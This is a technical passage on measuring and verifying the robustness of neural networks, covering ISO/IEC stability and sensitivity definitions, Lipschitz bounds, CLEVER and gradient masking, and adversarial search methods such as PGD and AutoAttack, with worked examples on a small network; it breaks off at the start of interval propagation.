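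Cohen and colleagues study camera-based detectors that locate a runway for a landing aircraft. They call a detection stable if the predicted box's IoU with the true runway box stays at or above a threshold throughout the perturbation set. Their method uses existing tools to find an interval for each of the four box coordinates. IoU falls as any coordinate moves away from its true value, so the worst box must combine endpoints of these intervals, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. A failed check does not prove that the detection is unstable, because the failing box may not result from any actual perturbation.

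The same IoU threshold is much stricter for small boxes. The true runway boxes in the images covered between 70 and 706 pixels. If a detector shifts a 10 × 7 box sideways by 3 pixels, the IoU is 49/91, or 0.54. For a 35 × 20 box, the same shift gives 640/760, or 0.84.

Other definitions ignore the box's position. For sonar images, *ROSAR* (2024) counts a failure if the box's class changes or its objectness score (the detector's confidence that the box contains an object) falls below a threshold. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a detector with 845 candidate boxes, which passes if at least one of them still predicts the same object with enough confidence. Ignoring the box's position is acceptable for an alarm that reports whether an object is present, but not for an aircraft that calculates its own position from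 the runway in the image.

### The ISO/IEC definitions

ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, the second part of the standard on neural network robustness, names four properties. ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft of Part 3 uses the same four names but gives some of them different meanings.

| Property | Part 2 (2023) | Draft of Part 3 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output remains the same when the inputs change | The ability to produce an invariant output under specified perturbations |
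| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when the inputs change | The ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood, or the variation in confidence, when the inputs vary |
| Relevance | The ranking of inputs by their impact on the output | Whether an output is acceptable, given how the inputs influenced it |
| Reachability | Whether an AI agent can reach a set of states in a given environment | The same question, tested on sequences of inputs |

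In the example network, the label stays the same within the 0.3 ball, which is a stability result, and g ranges from 0.3 to 2.7, which is a sensitivity result. In terms of relevance, x2 ranks above x1 at (1, 0.5) because changing x2 moves the margin three times as much. But at (0.5, 1) the second hidden unit outputs zero, so g = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1 and x1 and x2 tie. The draft of Part 3 warns that such results can vary widely from one input to another.

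Reachability concerns a network whose outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose a perturbation makes a controller steer a vehicle 1 centimetre too far to the left at every step. After 100 steps the vehicle is 1 metre off course, unless the controller corrects the drift. A test that treats every input as independent can't show whether it will.

Part 2 allows both closed stability questions ("is the variation under this threshold?") and open ones ("what is the largest stable domain?"). For the example network, a closed question is whether the label stays A for every L∞ perturbation of up to 0.3, and it does. The open question is how large the budget can be without changing the label, and the answer is any budget below 0.375. If the property is a margin of at least 1.2, the largest budget is only 0.075. The open question also needs a fixed shape, such as an L∞ ball, because otherwise the largest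 stable domain is the whole region that the network classifies as A.

A closed question gives a pass or a fail, which suits an acceptance test. Open questions are more useful for comparing networks. However, ISO/IEC accepts a comparison only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective.

The two meanings of sensitivity can cause confusion. Under Part 2, a highly sensitive network is one whose output varies a lot, whereas under the draft of Part 3, a network has the sensitivity property if its output stays close to where it was. If the permitted neighbourhood is 1.5 ± 1, the example network lacks this property under a budget of 0.3 because its output varies too much. The draft is also inconsistent, since a later passage describes a model as "sensitive to small input changes" when its performance drops significantly. A specification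 should therefore state the permitted output change in numbers rather than just require high or low sensitivity.

A note to Part 2's definition of sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", but under the definition itself, such a network should be more likely to change them. The note to the definition of stability has nearly the same wording, and correctly describes a more stable network as less likely to change its output when the input changes are noise. The drafters most likely reused that sentence and forgot to replace "less" with "more". Part 2's later section on sensitivity analysis follows the definition, so readers should do the same.

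If "less" is replaced with "more", the two notes describe a sensible aim, a network that ignores noise and responds to information. The definitions do not measure whether a network does this, because they treat every change in the output the same way.

### Too little change

The constant function g(x) = 1.5, used in place of the example network, gives the same label, margin and probability under any perturbation. It is perfectly stable but useless, because it classifies every input as A. Trained networks are rarely this extreme, but their outputs can be insensitive to information needed for correct classification.

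In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this with a network that can run backwards. Its last layer contains the class scores and a second set of values that the classifier doesn't use. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the unused values from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, within the range of 24.7% to 30.4% for several standard networks of the time. A search on a standard network, ResNet152, produced the same kind of failure, though the scores were only approximately equal.

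Any network that reduces an image to 1,000 scores has to discard information, so different images can share the same scores. The problem is that the discarded information included what the image showed.

A second experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues suggests how this can arise. They added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that revealed the digit's class. A standard network made no errors on such images, but its error rate was 73.8% on test images without the pixel. When the background texture revealed the class during training but was random in the test, the error rate was 87.8%. The network had learned to rely on the clue and made little use of the digit's shape. Its output would probably have been very stable in a test that altered the shape but kept the clue. The researchers also trained their reversible network with an objective that discourages leaving class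 information in the unused values. This lowered its error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test.

Training for stability can make a network less sensitive to changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to withstand norm-bounded perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended networks to invariance examples, which are inputs altered so that the correct answer changes but the network's output does not.

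*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* tested this with human judges. For each of 100 MNIST digits, an algorithm searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of the digits. With a budget of 0.4, the algorithm succeeded on 37% and the manual changes on 88%.

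The researchers then tested these digits on a network with a formal proof of robustness. The proof guaranteed the original, correct label for 87% of the test set under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered by 0.4, the network kept the original label in 96% of cases, but its label matched the human judges' label in only 63%. On the hand-altered digits, the labels matched in 12% of cases. The proof is mathematically correct, but its perturbation limit of 0.4 exceeds the upper limit of 0.369 that follows from the class distances of Yang and colleagues.

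An undefended network did better than the robust networks on the digits whose human label had changed. At a budget of 0.4, it agreed with people on 51% of them, compared with 8% for one of the robust networks. These percentages rest on few images, but the pattern was similar across the robust networks. Even training with budgets below 0.1 made networks more vulnerable to these larger changes. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made the networks agree with people more often, although those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

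Researchers can also look for excessive invariance directly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but activate a chosen unit equally. The search was run on 12 class units of a robust network, with 10 natural reference images for each, and found very different images with the same activation. People still have to judge whether these images show the same class, because an image can change greatly without changing its correct label.

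Besides a stability result, an evaluation therefore needs accuracy on unperturbed data and a test with changes that should alter the output. Suppose the specification assigns (0.4, 0.1) to class B. The example network gives g = −0.3 there and passes the second test, while the constant function fails it.

### Changes that the output should follow

To test for a required change, a tester doesn't need to know the correct output, only how it should relate to another output. Software testers call this relationship a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines it as a necessary property of a function over several inputs and their outputs. The tester runs a source case, changes its input to create a follow-up case, and checks the relation between the two results. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same value for x and for π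 − x, and a tester can check this without knowing what that value should be.

Stability is the simplest relation of this kind, with the rule that the two outputs must be equal. Other relations require a particular change:

- If a tester shifts a photograph 5 pixels to the right, the detected box should also move 5 pixels to the right.
- If a tester adds a positive phrase to a product review, the network's confidence that the review is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount.

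The second example is in the draft of Part 3 and comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software. The draft lists it among examples of stability, even though the desired result is a change.

Metamorphic tests need no labelled data, so operators can run them on inputs from actual use. But as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020) notes, writing the relations generally requires knowledge of the problem domain. The shift relation, for instance, fails for an object at the edge of the photograph because the shift cuts part of it off. Passing a relation does not prove that either output is correct. A detector whose box is always 20 pixels too low can pass the shift test. The constant function passes any relation that only requires the output not to fall, so at least one relation must require the output to change.

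### One input or the whole domain

Everything measured so far at (1, 0.5) is a local result. ISO/IEC's example of a local property is that a photograph of a car keeps its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof of this covers only that photograph. A global property holds for every input in the domain, which makes it more useful for a specification but harder to write. ISO/IEC points out that writing one is easier when the inputs have a clear meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions. Engineers can state valid ranges for such inputs, but they can't easily list the pixel values that make up a valid street scene.

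In the example network, the relation that raising x1 must never lower g holds near (1, 0.5). It also holds globally if neither sensor can give a negative reading. It fails if x2 can be negative, because raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 at x2 = −1 lowers g from −2 to −2.5. A claim that a property holds globally therefore means little unless the domain is specified.

Some properties make sense only locally. Suppose a specification required any two inputs within 0.1 of each other, anywhere in the domain, to have the same label. The example network changes its decision where g = 0, for instance at (0.625, 0.125), and inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Any network that uses both labels on a connected domain has such a boundary, so only a constant classifier could meet this specification. Casadio and colleagues therefore consider limits on output change desirable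 globally, but not the class-based definitions.

One solution is to have the network give no label near the boundary. In the example network, an L∞ perturbation of 0.1 cannot change g by more than 0.4. If the network gives a label only when g is above 0.4 or below −0.4, no two inputs within 0.1 of each other can get opposite labels. Some inputs then get no label, so a tester has to report how many.

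A global limit on how fast the output can change also means that local checks need little computation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that uses such limits to certify individual outputs while the network is in use, whereas most earlier work on formally verified robustness may require separate reasoning for each output. The paper also reports errors in the design and implementation of earlier global certifiers that could have led them to certify outputs that were not robust.

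The available tools often determine which inputs a stability check covers. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) aims to limit how far a drone controller's output can move under small perturbations, but checks this property only around each training point because of limitations in Marabou. Such a check can find unstable points and compare controllers, but it does not cover flight conditions outside the small regions around the training points.

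## Slope measures: gradients, Jacobians and Lipschitz constants

Near (1, 0.5), the example network's margin changes three times as fast with x2 as with x1. Engineers can use such slopes to predict the effect of a perturbation without running the network on every perturbed input. The slope at one input gives only an estimate of this effect. Engineers can guarantee a maximum effect within a region by finding a limit on the slope throughout it, but that limit is much harder to compute.

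### The first-order estimate

The gradient of a score is the list of its slopes, one for each input value. At (1, 0.5), the simplified formula g = x1 + 3·x2 − 1 gives a gradient of (1, 3). For a large network, software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which finds every slope in a single backward pass through the layers.

If v is the gradient, a small perturbation δ changes the margin by about v1·δ1 + … + vn·δn. The perturbation that lowers the margin most depends on the norm that limits δ:

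- Under L∞, every value moves by ε in the harmful direction, as in the fast gradient sign method. The margin falls by ε times the sum of the |vi|, which is the gradient's L1 norm.
- Under L1, the whole budget goes to the value with the steepest slope. The margin falls by ε times the largest |vi|, the gradient's L∞ norm.
- Under L2, each value moves in proportion to its slope, and the margin falls by ε times the gradient's L2 norm.

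The gradient is measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. For an Lp limit, the dual is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. To first order, a perturbation of size at most ε changes a score by at most ε times the dual norm of the score's gradient. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of its gradient estimates the distance to the decision boundary.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of (1, 3) | Estimated distance | Input reached |
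|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| L2 | √10 = 3.16 | 1.5 / 3.16 = 0.474 | (0.85, 0.05) |
| L∞ | 4 | 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 | (0.625, 0.125) |

Putting any of these three inputs into the full formula gives g = 0. The estimates are exact because the nearest part of the decision boundary lies on the same linear piece of the network as (1, 0.5).

### When a single slope misleads

The estimate can be far too optimistic if an engineer takes the slope of a probability instead of a score. At (3, 2), the example network has a margin of 8 and the gradient is still (1, 3), so the L∞ distance to the boundary is 8/4 = 2. Softmax gives class A a probability of 0.9997 there. This is so close to 1 that softmax saturates, and the probability's slopes are only 0.0003 times those of the margin. Using them to estimate the distance to the boundary, where the probability is 0.5, would give 373. Taking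 slopes from the scores before softmax avoids this error.

Kinks cause a similar error. If the sensors can give negative readings, both hidden units output zero at (−0.2, 0.1). The network classifies this input as B with a margin of 1, and the gradient is (0, 0), so the first-order estimate puts the decision boundary infinitely far away. But the gradient is zero only until the first hidden unit switches on, and raising both readings by 0.3 reaches the boundary at (0.1, 0.4), where g = 0.

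Kinks are more likely to make the first-order estimate inaccurate when the budget is large. With an L∞ budget of 1 around (1, 0.5), the estimate predicts that g can fall from 1.5 to −2.5, at the input (0, −0.5). The actual value there is −1.5, because the first hidden unit switches off between the two inputs. The lowest value in the ball is −2, at (0.5, −0.5), so the estimate gives the wrong size for the largest drop and the wrong input for it. Adversarial examples for real networks also cross kinks, as noted earlier.

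### Jacobians and average sensitivity

A network with several outputs has a gradient for each of them. The Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are these gradients, so its entry Jij is the slope of output i with respect to input j. The example network's hidden layer has two outputs, and its Jacobian at (1, 0.5) has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Two norms of this matrix are in common use. The spectral norm is the largest L2 change in the output per unit of L2 change in the input, so it describes a worst case. For the hidden layer it is 1.41. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here 2, and it describes an average. If every input has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square size of the output change is σ times the Frobenius norm. (The Frobenius norm is the larger of the two because noise of σ in both readings has a typical L2 size of 1.41σ.)

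The margin's Jacobian has one row, (1, 3), so both norms equal √10. The four perturbed inputs in the first section, with each reading off by 0.1, changed the margin by 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.4. The root mean square of these changes is 0.316, or 0.1 × √10. For bank models, Prakash R and colleagues also take the root mean square of the changes in the prediction, perturbing each record many times and averaging the result over all records. They advise keeping the budget small. If a large change to an important input barely moves the prediction, the model may have failed to learn from that input.

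For a time, researchers hoped the Jacobian would also help explain why some networks do better than others on new data. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. In most experiments they kept only networks that made no errors on the training images. They averaged the Frobenius norm of the probabilities' Jacobian over the test images, which requires no labels. Networks with a lower average tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Training on random labels raised the norm, and adding shifted copies of the training images lowered it. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the work to convolutional networks, the usual design for images, and reported that sensitivity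 predicts the test loss even before training.

These correlations hold across many networks and are much less reliable for a single input. Novak and colleagues found that the inputs with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified inputs had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Saturation is enough to produce this pattern, since a network's output probabilities are as flat when it is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. Novak and colleagues also warn against applying the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to expect small input changes to have little effect on the correct output.

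### From slopes to a guarantee

A guarantee requires a limit on the slope everywhere that a perturbation could lead. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs u and v in its domain,

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L · ‖u − v‖.

The constant is global if this holds over the whole domain and local if it holds in a ball around one input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, survey the theory. On a domain without gaps or dents (a convex one), the smallest valid constant of a smooth function is the largest dual norm that its gradient reaches. A ReLU network has no gradient at a kink, but the gradients of the adjoining pieces serve instead. The example network has four pieces:

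| Positive hidden units | Gradient | Dual norm for L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 3) | 4 |
| only h1 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| only h2 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

The global constant for L∞ is therefore 4. A perturbation of size r can lower a margin m by at most 4r, so the decision cannot change while r is below m/4. At (1, 0.5), this guarantees the decision up to 0.375, which is also the true distance. At (−0.2, 0.1), where the gradient was zero, it guarantees 1/4 = 0.25. The true distance is 0.3, so the guarantee is correct but slightly conservative.

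With more than two classes, each rival class needs its own Lipschitz constant, calculated for the difference between the chosen class's score and the rival's. Dividing each score gap by its constant gives a ratio for each rival. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the decision holds for perturbations up to the smallest of these ratios. The rival with the highest score does not always have the smallest ratio. In the earlier example with scores of 4.1 for "car", 3.8 for "truck" and 0.2 for "airplane", suppose the constants are 2 for car against truck and 30 for car against airplane. The ratios are 0.3/2 = 0.15 and 3.9/30 = 0.13, so "airplane" sets the limit.

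A local constant can give a larger guarantee because it leaves out steep slopes elsewhere in the domain. But it is valid only inside its ball, so the guaranteed radius is the smaller of the ratio and the ball's radius R. For instance, every slope is zero within an L∞ distance of 0.05 of (−0.2, 0.1). The local constant for that ball is 0 and the ratio is infinite, but the guaranteed radius is only 0.05.

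The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid function, the two-class softmax formula given earlier, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/4, where earlier papers had reported 1. In the example network, an L∞ perturbation of 0.1 can change the margin by at most 0.4, and so the probability by at most 0.1. The older value would give a limit of 0.4, which is valid but four times as large.

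Lipschitz constants can also bound errors that build up over time, as with the earlier vehicle that drifts by 1 centimetre per step. Suppose the controller and vehicle together have a constant of 0.9 from one step to the next, so an existing error shrinks by at least 10% per step. The total drift then never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 centimetres.

### Multiplying the layers

The table above lists four linear pieces, but a large network has too many to list. The simplest alternative is to find a Lipschitz constant for each layer and multiply the constants together. The product is a valid upper bound for the whole network because the first layer can enlarge a change by at most a factor of its constant, the second by at most a factor of its own, and so on. ReLU has a constant of 1 and biases don't affect a layer's constant, so the bound depends only on the weights.

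For the L∞ norm, a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. In the example network, this is 2 for the hidden layer and 2 + 1 = 3 for the output layer. Their product, 6, guarantees a radius of only 1.5/6 = 0.25 instead of 0.375.

| Norm of the perturbation | Product bound | True constant | Radius from the product | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
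| L1 | 4 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| L∞ | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The L∞ product is too high because it combines two changes that can't happen together. An error of 0.1 in each reading can lower h1 by 0.2 if both readings fall, or raise h2 by 0.2 if x1 rises and x2 falls. The L2 bound is exact here only because of the particular weights.

The product can also differ between networks that compute the same function. If we multiply the weights entering h1 by 10 and divide the weight leaving it by 10, the function stays the same, but the L∞ product rises from 6 to 24. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that any ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large products (they work with L2). They also give an example in which one unit computes ReLU(1000x) and the next multiplies the result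 by −1000 and applies ReLU again. The product is a million, but the true constant is zero because the last unit always outputs zero. For trained networks, they cite published cases in which the product is too large by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰. With a factor of 100, the product would guarantee a safe distance of only 0.005 when the true distance is 0.5.

### Tighter bounds

LipSDP (2019) obtains tighter L2 bounds by using the fact that ReLU never decreases. In ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), for example, both terms move in the same direction when x changes, so their changes partly cancel and the difference can change by at most 3 per unit of x. If the terms could move in opposite directions, the limit would be 3 + 2 = 5. LipSDP writes the non-decreasing property of each ReLU as a quadratic inequality, gives every inequality a non-negative weight, and searches for the weights that prove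 the smallest Lipschitz constant. The search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that its version of the theorem requires a diagonal matrix of weights, unlike the 2019 original. This difference matters to anyone who implements the method from the older paper.

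The true Lipschitz constant of ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) is 1, because both units switch on at zero and the difference equals ReLU(x). LipSDP can't compute this value because it doesn't use the biases, and with other biases the first unit could be on while the second is off, giving a slope of 3. Kuang and colleagues show that the resulting error can grow with the width of each layer and multiply from layer to layer.

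The main practical obstacle to computing Lipschitz bounds is network size. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds of any method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but scales badly to the deep and wide networks used in practice. Methods that compute the constant exactly scale even worse, since their running time can grow exponentially. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes two successors to LipSDP. ECLipsE works layer by layer and gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments, while EP-LipSDP turns the task into an eigenvalue problem without loosening the bound.

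Kuang and colleagues compared some of the options on a three-layer network trained on MNIST:

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product after the best rescaling found | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

They expected LipSDP itself to take several times longer than ECLipsE. For any given margin, ECLipsE's bound guarantees a radius 50% larger than the plain product. Rescaling achieves more than half of the reduction in about a tenth of the time, so it is worth trying first. These results come from one small network, and the gap may differ in others.

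Developers can also train a network so that the product bound is reasonably tight. Kuang and colleagues did this with an activation function built from sines and cosines. Under most of the Lipschitz limits they tested, their classifiers had a lower training objective (cross-entropy) than four established kinds of Lipschitz-limited network. An assessor who receives a finished ReLU network cannot use this option. Still, the product bound's poor reputation comes partly from networks that were not designed to make it tight.

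### Estimating the constant by sampling

In 2018, no method could compute useful bounds for large image classifiers, so Weng and colleagues proposed to estimate the local constant instead. Their score, CLEVER, takes four steps:

1. Draw random inputs from a ball around the image, in 500 batches of 1,024.
2. Compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each input and keep the largest value in each batch.
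3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 batch maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the local constant.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate, and limit the result to the radius of the ball.

The third step is needed because the largest slope in a sample is rarely the largest in the ball. Using the sample's maximum would make the constant too small and the radius too large. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the suitably scaled maximum of many independent draws can approach only three families of distribution, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues tested the reverse Weibull's fit and, for nearly all of their images, could not reject it.

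Weng and colleagues then compared the scores with the smallest perturbations that two attack algorithms could find. If an attack changes the decision, the true distance is no larger than the attack's perturbation, so a valid lower bound can't exceed it. On three ImageNet classifiers, the L∞ scores always passed this check. The L2 scores failed it on up to 4% of images for two of the networks, and on 15% to 25% for Inception-v3, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. But the check may miss some errors, because a score could pass and still be too high if the attacks didn't find the smallest perturbation.

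Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and constructed a case where the estimate fails completely. Suppose a preprocessing step rounds each of the example network's readings up to the next tenth. The margin then changes only in jumps, and its slope is zero at almost every input. CLEVER would sample only zero slopes and return its highest possible score. Yet lowering both readings by 0.4, to (0.6, 0.1), changes the decision. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory doesn't apply to it. But Goodfellow showed that replacing each jump with a very steep ramp makes the theory apply, and the estimate still fails because random samples almost never land on the ramps.

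This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of the nine defences it examined from a 2018 conference relied on it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and argues for a metric that would reveal it without a specially designed attack for every suspect network.

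Goodfellow added that masking can arise by accident. Computers round numbers, so the slope of a heavily saturated sigmoid unit can round to exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who sees a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is meant for designers who know every step of their system and can handle a rounding step by computing the slopes as if it left its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two steps that mask gradients. For the class ranked second, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 when the images were reduced to 3 bits per colour, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. Neither step produced a falsely high score. They also point out that CLEVER uses the network's outputs from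 before softmax, and that sampling many nearby inputs makes it likely to escape small areas of masked gradient.

The reply deals with the rounding example if the user knows about the rounding. It does not solve silent failure, and using the scores before softmax doesn't help when hidden units saturate. The estimate is still not a bound. ISO's draft of Part 3 includes a similar method based on extreme value theory, but only for comparing models. Even comparisons need care. In Weng and colleagues' first paper, defensive distillation raised the average L2 score of an MNIST network by 20%, while the perturbation that the stronger attack needed grew by only 3%.

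### Curvature

Curvature measures how quickly the slope itself changes. If a network uses smooth activation functions, an engineer can combine the slope at the input with a limit on curvature nearby. Let γ be the margin, b the dual norm of the gradient at the input, and a the largest curvature in the surrounding ball. A perturbation of size r can lower the margin by at most b·r + a·r²/2. Weng and colleagues set this equal to γ and obtain the guaranteed radius

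r = (√(b² + 2aγ) − b) / a,

again limited to the radius of the ball. Suppose that a smooth network has the example network's margin of 1.5 and L2 slope of √10, with a curvature of at most 2. Then r = (4 − 3.16)/2 = 0.419. The first-order estimate of 0.474 would be too optimistic if the slope steepened towards the boundary.

The formula gives a guarantee only if a is a true upper limit. Weng and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling, so the objections to CLEVER apply here too. Neither the first-order nor the second-order score is consistently better. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the class ranked second, but for only 24% when the target was random.

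A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output bends only where linear pieces meet. Novak and colleagues therefore counted how many linear pieces an image passes through as it shifts sideways. This count depended heavily on the number of units, so it was little use for comparing networks of different sizes. The draft of Part 3 describes another curvature measure, for the surface formed by a network's outputs. It rests on the assumption that a simpler surface means a more robust network, and the draft again limits its use to comparisons.

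### Variance-based indices

Slopes show how strongly the output responds to each input, but not how much each input actually varies. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, combine the two. The engineer specifies a probability distribution for every input and calculates what share of the output's variance each one causes. The first-order index of input xj is

Sj = Var(E[g | xj]) / Var(g),

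where E[g | xj] is the average output when xj is fixed and the other inputs vary.

Suppose the example network's two readings have independent errors, spread evenly over ±0.1. Near (1, 0.5), the errors contribute to the output variance in the ratio 1² to 3², so the indices are 0.1 for x1 and 0.9 for x2. If the errors are instead spread evenly over ±0.2 for x1 and ±0.05 for x2, the indices become 0.64 and 0.36. The gradient is still (1, 3), but most of the variation now comes from x1, so a better first sensor would reduce it more than a better second one.

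If the errors are large enough to cross a kink, the effect of one reading can depend on the other. First-order indices leave out this interaction, so they add up to less than 1. Each input's total-effect index includes all the interactions involving that input. The usual interpretation of these indices requires the inputs to vary independently, which neighbouring pixels do not. Standard sampling schemes also need many runs of the network for every input. The method therefore suits a few sensor readings or physical parameters, such as brightness and viewing angle, better than thousands of separate pixels.

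Sobol indices describe variance, so they can understate an input's part in the worst case. With equal sensor errors of up to 0.1, x1 accounts for 10% of the variance in the margin but 25% of the largest possible fall (0.1 out of 0.4).

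## The smallest perturbation that changes a decision

The robustness radius of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision. For the example network at (1, 0.5), it is the L∞ distance of 0.375 calculated earlier. Engineers can rarely calculate the radius exactly for large networks, so they normally settle for an upper and a lower bound.

A perturbed input that receives a different decision, called a counterexample, gives an upper bound on the radius. Lowering both of the example network's readings by 0.4 gives (0.6, 0.1), where g = −0.1 and the decision is B, so the radius is at most 0.4. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within some budget changes the decision. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove this, because it may have missed a counterexample. A failed attempt at a proof doesn't show that a counterexample exists.

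The same evidence gives bounds on robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 100 test images correctly. If a search finds counterexamples for 30 of them and a proof rules them out for another 60, the robust accuracy on these images lies between 60% and 70%.

### Searching along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, introduced earlier, uses the whole perturbation budget in one step. It needs only one gradient calculation, and on a single linear piece it finds the worst case. If the gradient changes along the way, one large step can miss the worst case.

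Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes a value outside the perturbation set, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value. In the earlier example with an L∞ budget of 1 around (1, 0.5), the fast gradient sign method ends at (0, −0.5), where g = −1.5. PGD with steps of 0.25 finds a lower value:

| Steps taken | Input | g | Gradient there |
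|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | (1, 3) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | (1, 3) |
| 3 | (0.25, −0.25) | −1.5 | (−1, 1) |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5) | −2 | (−1, 1) |

After three steps, h1 has fallen to zero, and lowering x1 would now raise g. (Software normally treats the slope of ReLU at exactly zero as zero.) PGD therefore raises x1, and its next step reaches the lowest value of g in the ball.

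DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary rather than the worst input in a fixed ball. It approximates the network as linear at the current input, moves to the nearest point on the boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the decision changes. From (0.9, 1), where g = 2.8 and the gradient is (2, 2), DeepFool moves to (0.2, 0.3), at an L2 distance of 0.99. But the boundary also passes through (0.61, 0.13), which is on another linear piece and only 0.92 away. DeepFool's distance is therefore an upper bound on the radius, but 8% too large.

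### Why weak searches overstate robustness

A search that misses a counterexample makes the network look more robust than it is. At (−0.2, 0.1), for example, the example network's gradient is zero, so neither the fast gradient sign method nor PGD can move if it starts there. But the input (0.15, 0.45), which is within an L∞ budget of 0.35, changes the decision. PGD can find it by starting from a random point in the ball. In about 37% of the ball, h1 is positive and the gradient leads to (0.15, 0.45). Ten random starts will still all miss the counterexample about 1% of the time.

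Poor settings have the same effect. A search that takes ten steps of 0.001 can change a pixel by at most 0.01, which is less than a third of a budget of 8/255.

Simple checks can expose some of these problems. With an unlimited budget, a search should succeed on every image, because it could replace the image with one from another class. The search from (−0.2, 0.1) fails this check, since it doesn't move at any budget. If adding random noise produces more counterexamples than following the gradient, the gradient is probably misleading.

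Researchers have also standardised the search. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Three of them follow gradients in different ways. The other makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses only the network's resulting scores, so masked gradients don't stop it. AutoAttack also adjusts its step sizes automatically, so testers have fewer settings to get wrong. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers under the same norm and budget. It accepts only networks with usable gradients and no random steps, because a fixed set of attacks may be unreliable on other designs.

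Even a strong standard search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The strong CIFAR-10 model described earlier misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images, so its bound is 73.7%, and a better attack could lower it.

### A proof with intervals

A verifier, or formal verification tool, has to cover every input in the perturbation set, and there are infinitely many. Interval propagation does this by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values. With an L∞ budget of ε around (1, 0.5), the calculation for the example network has four steps:

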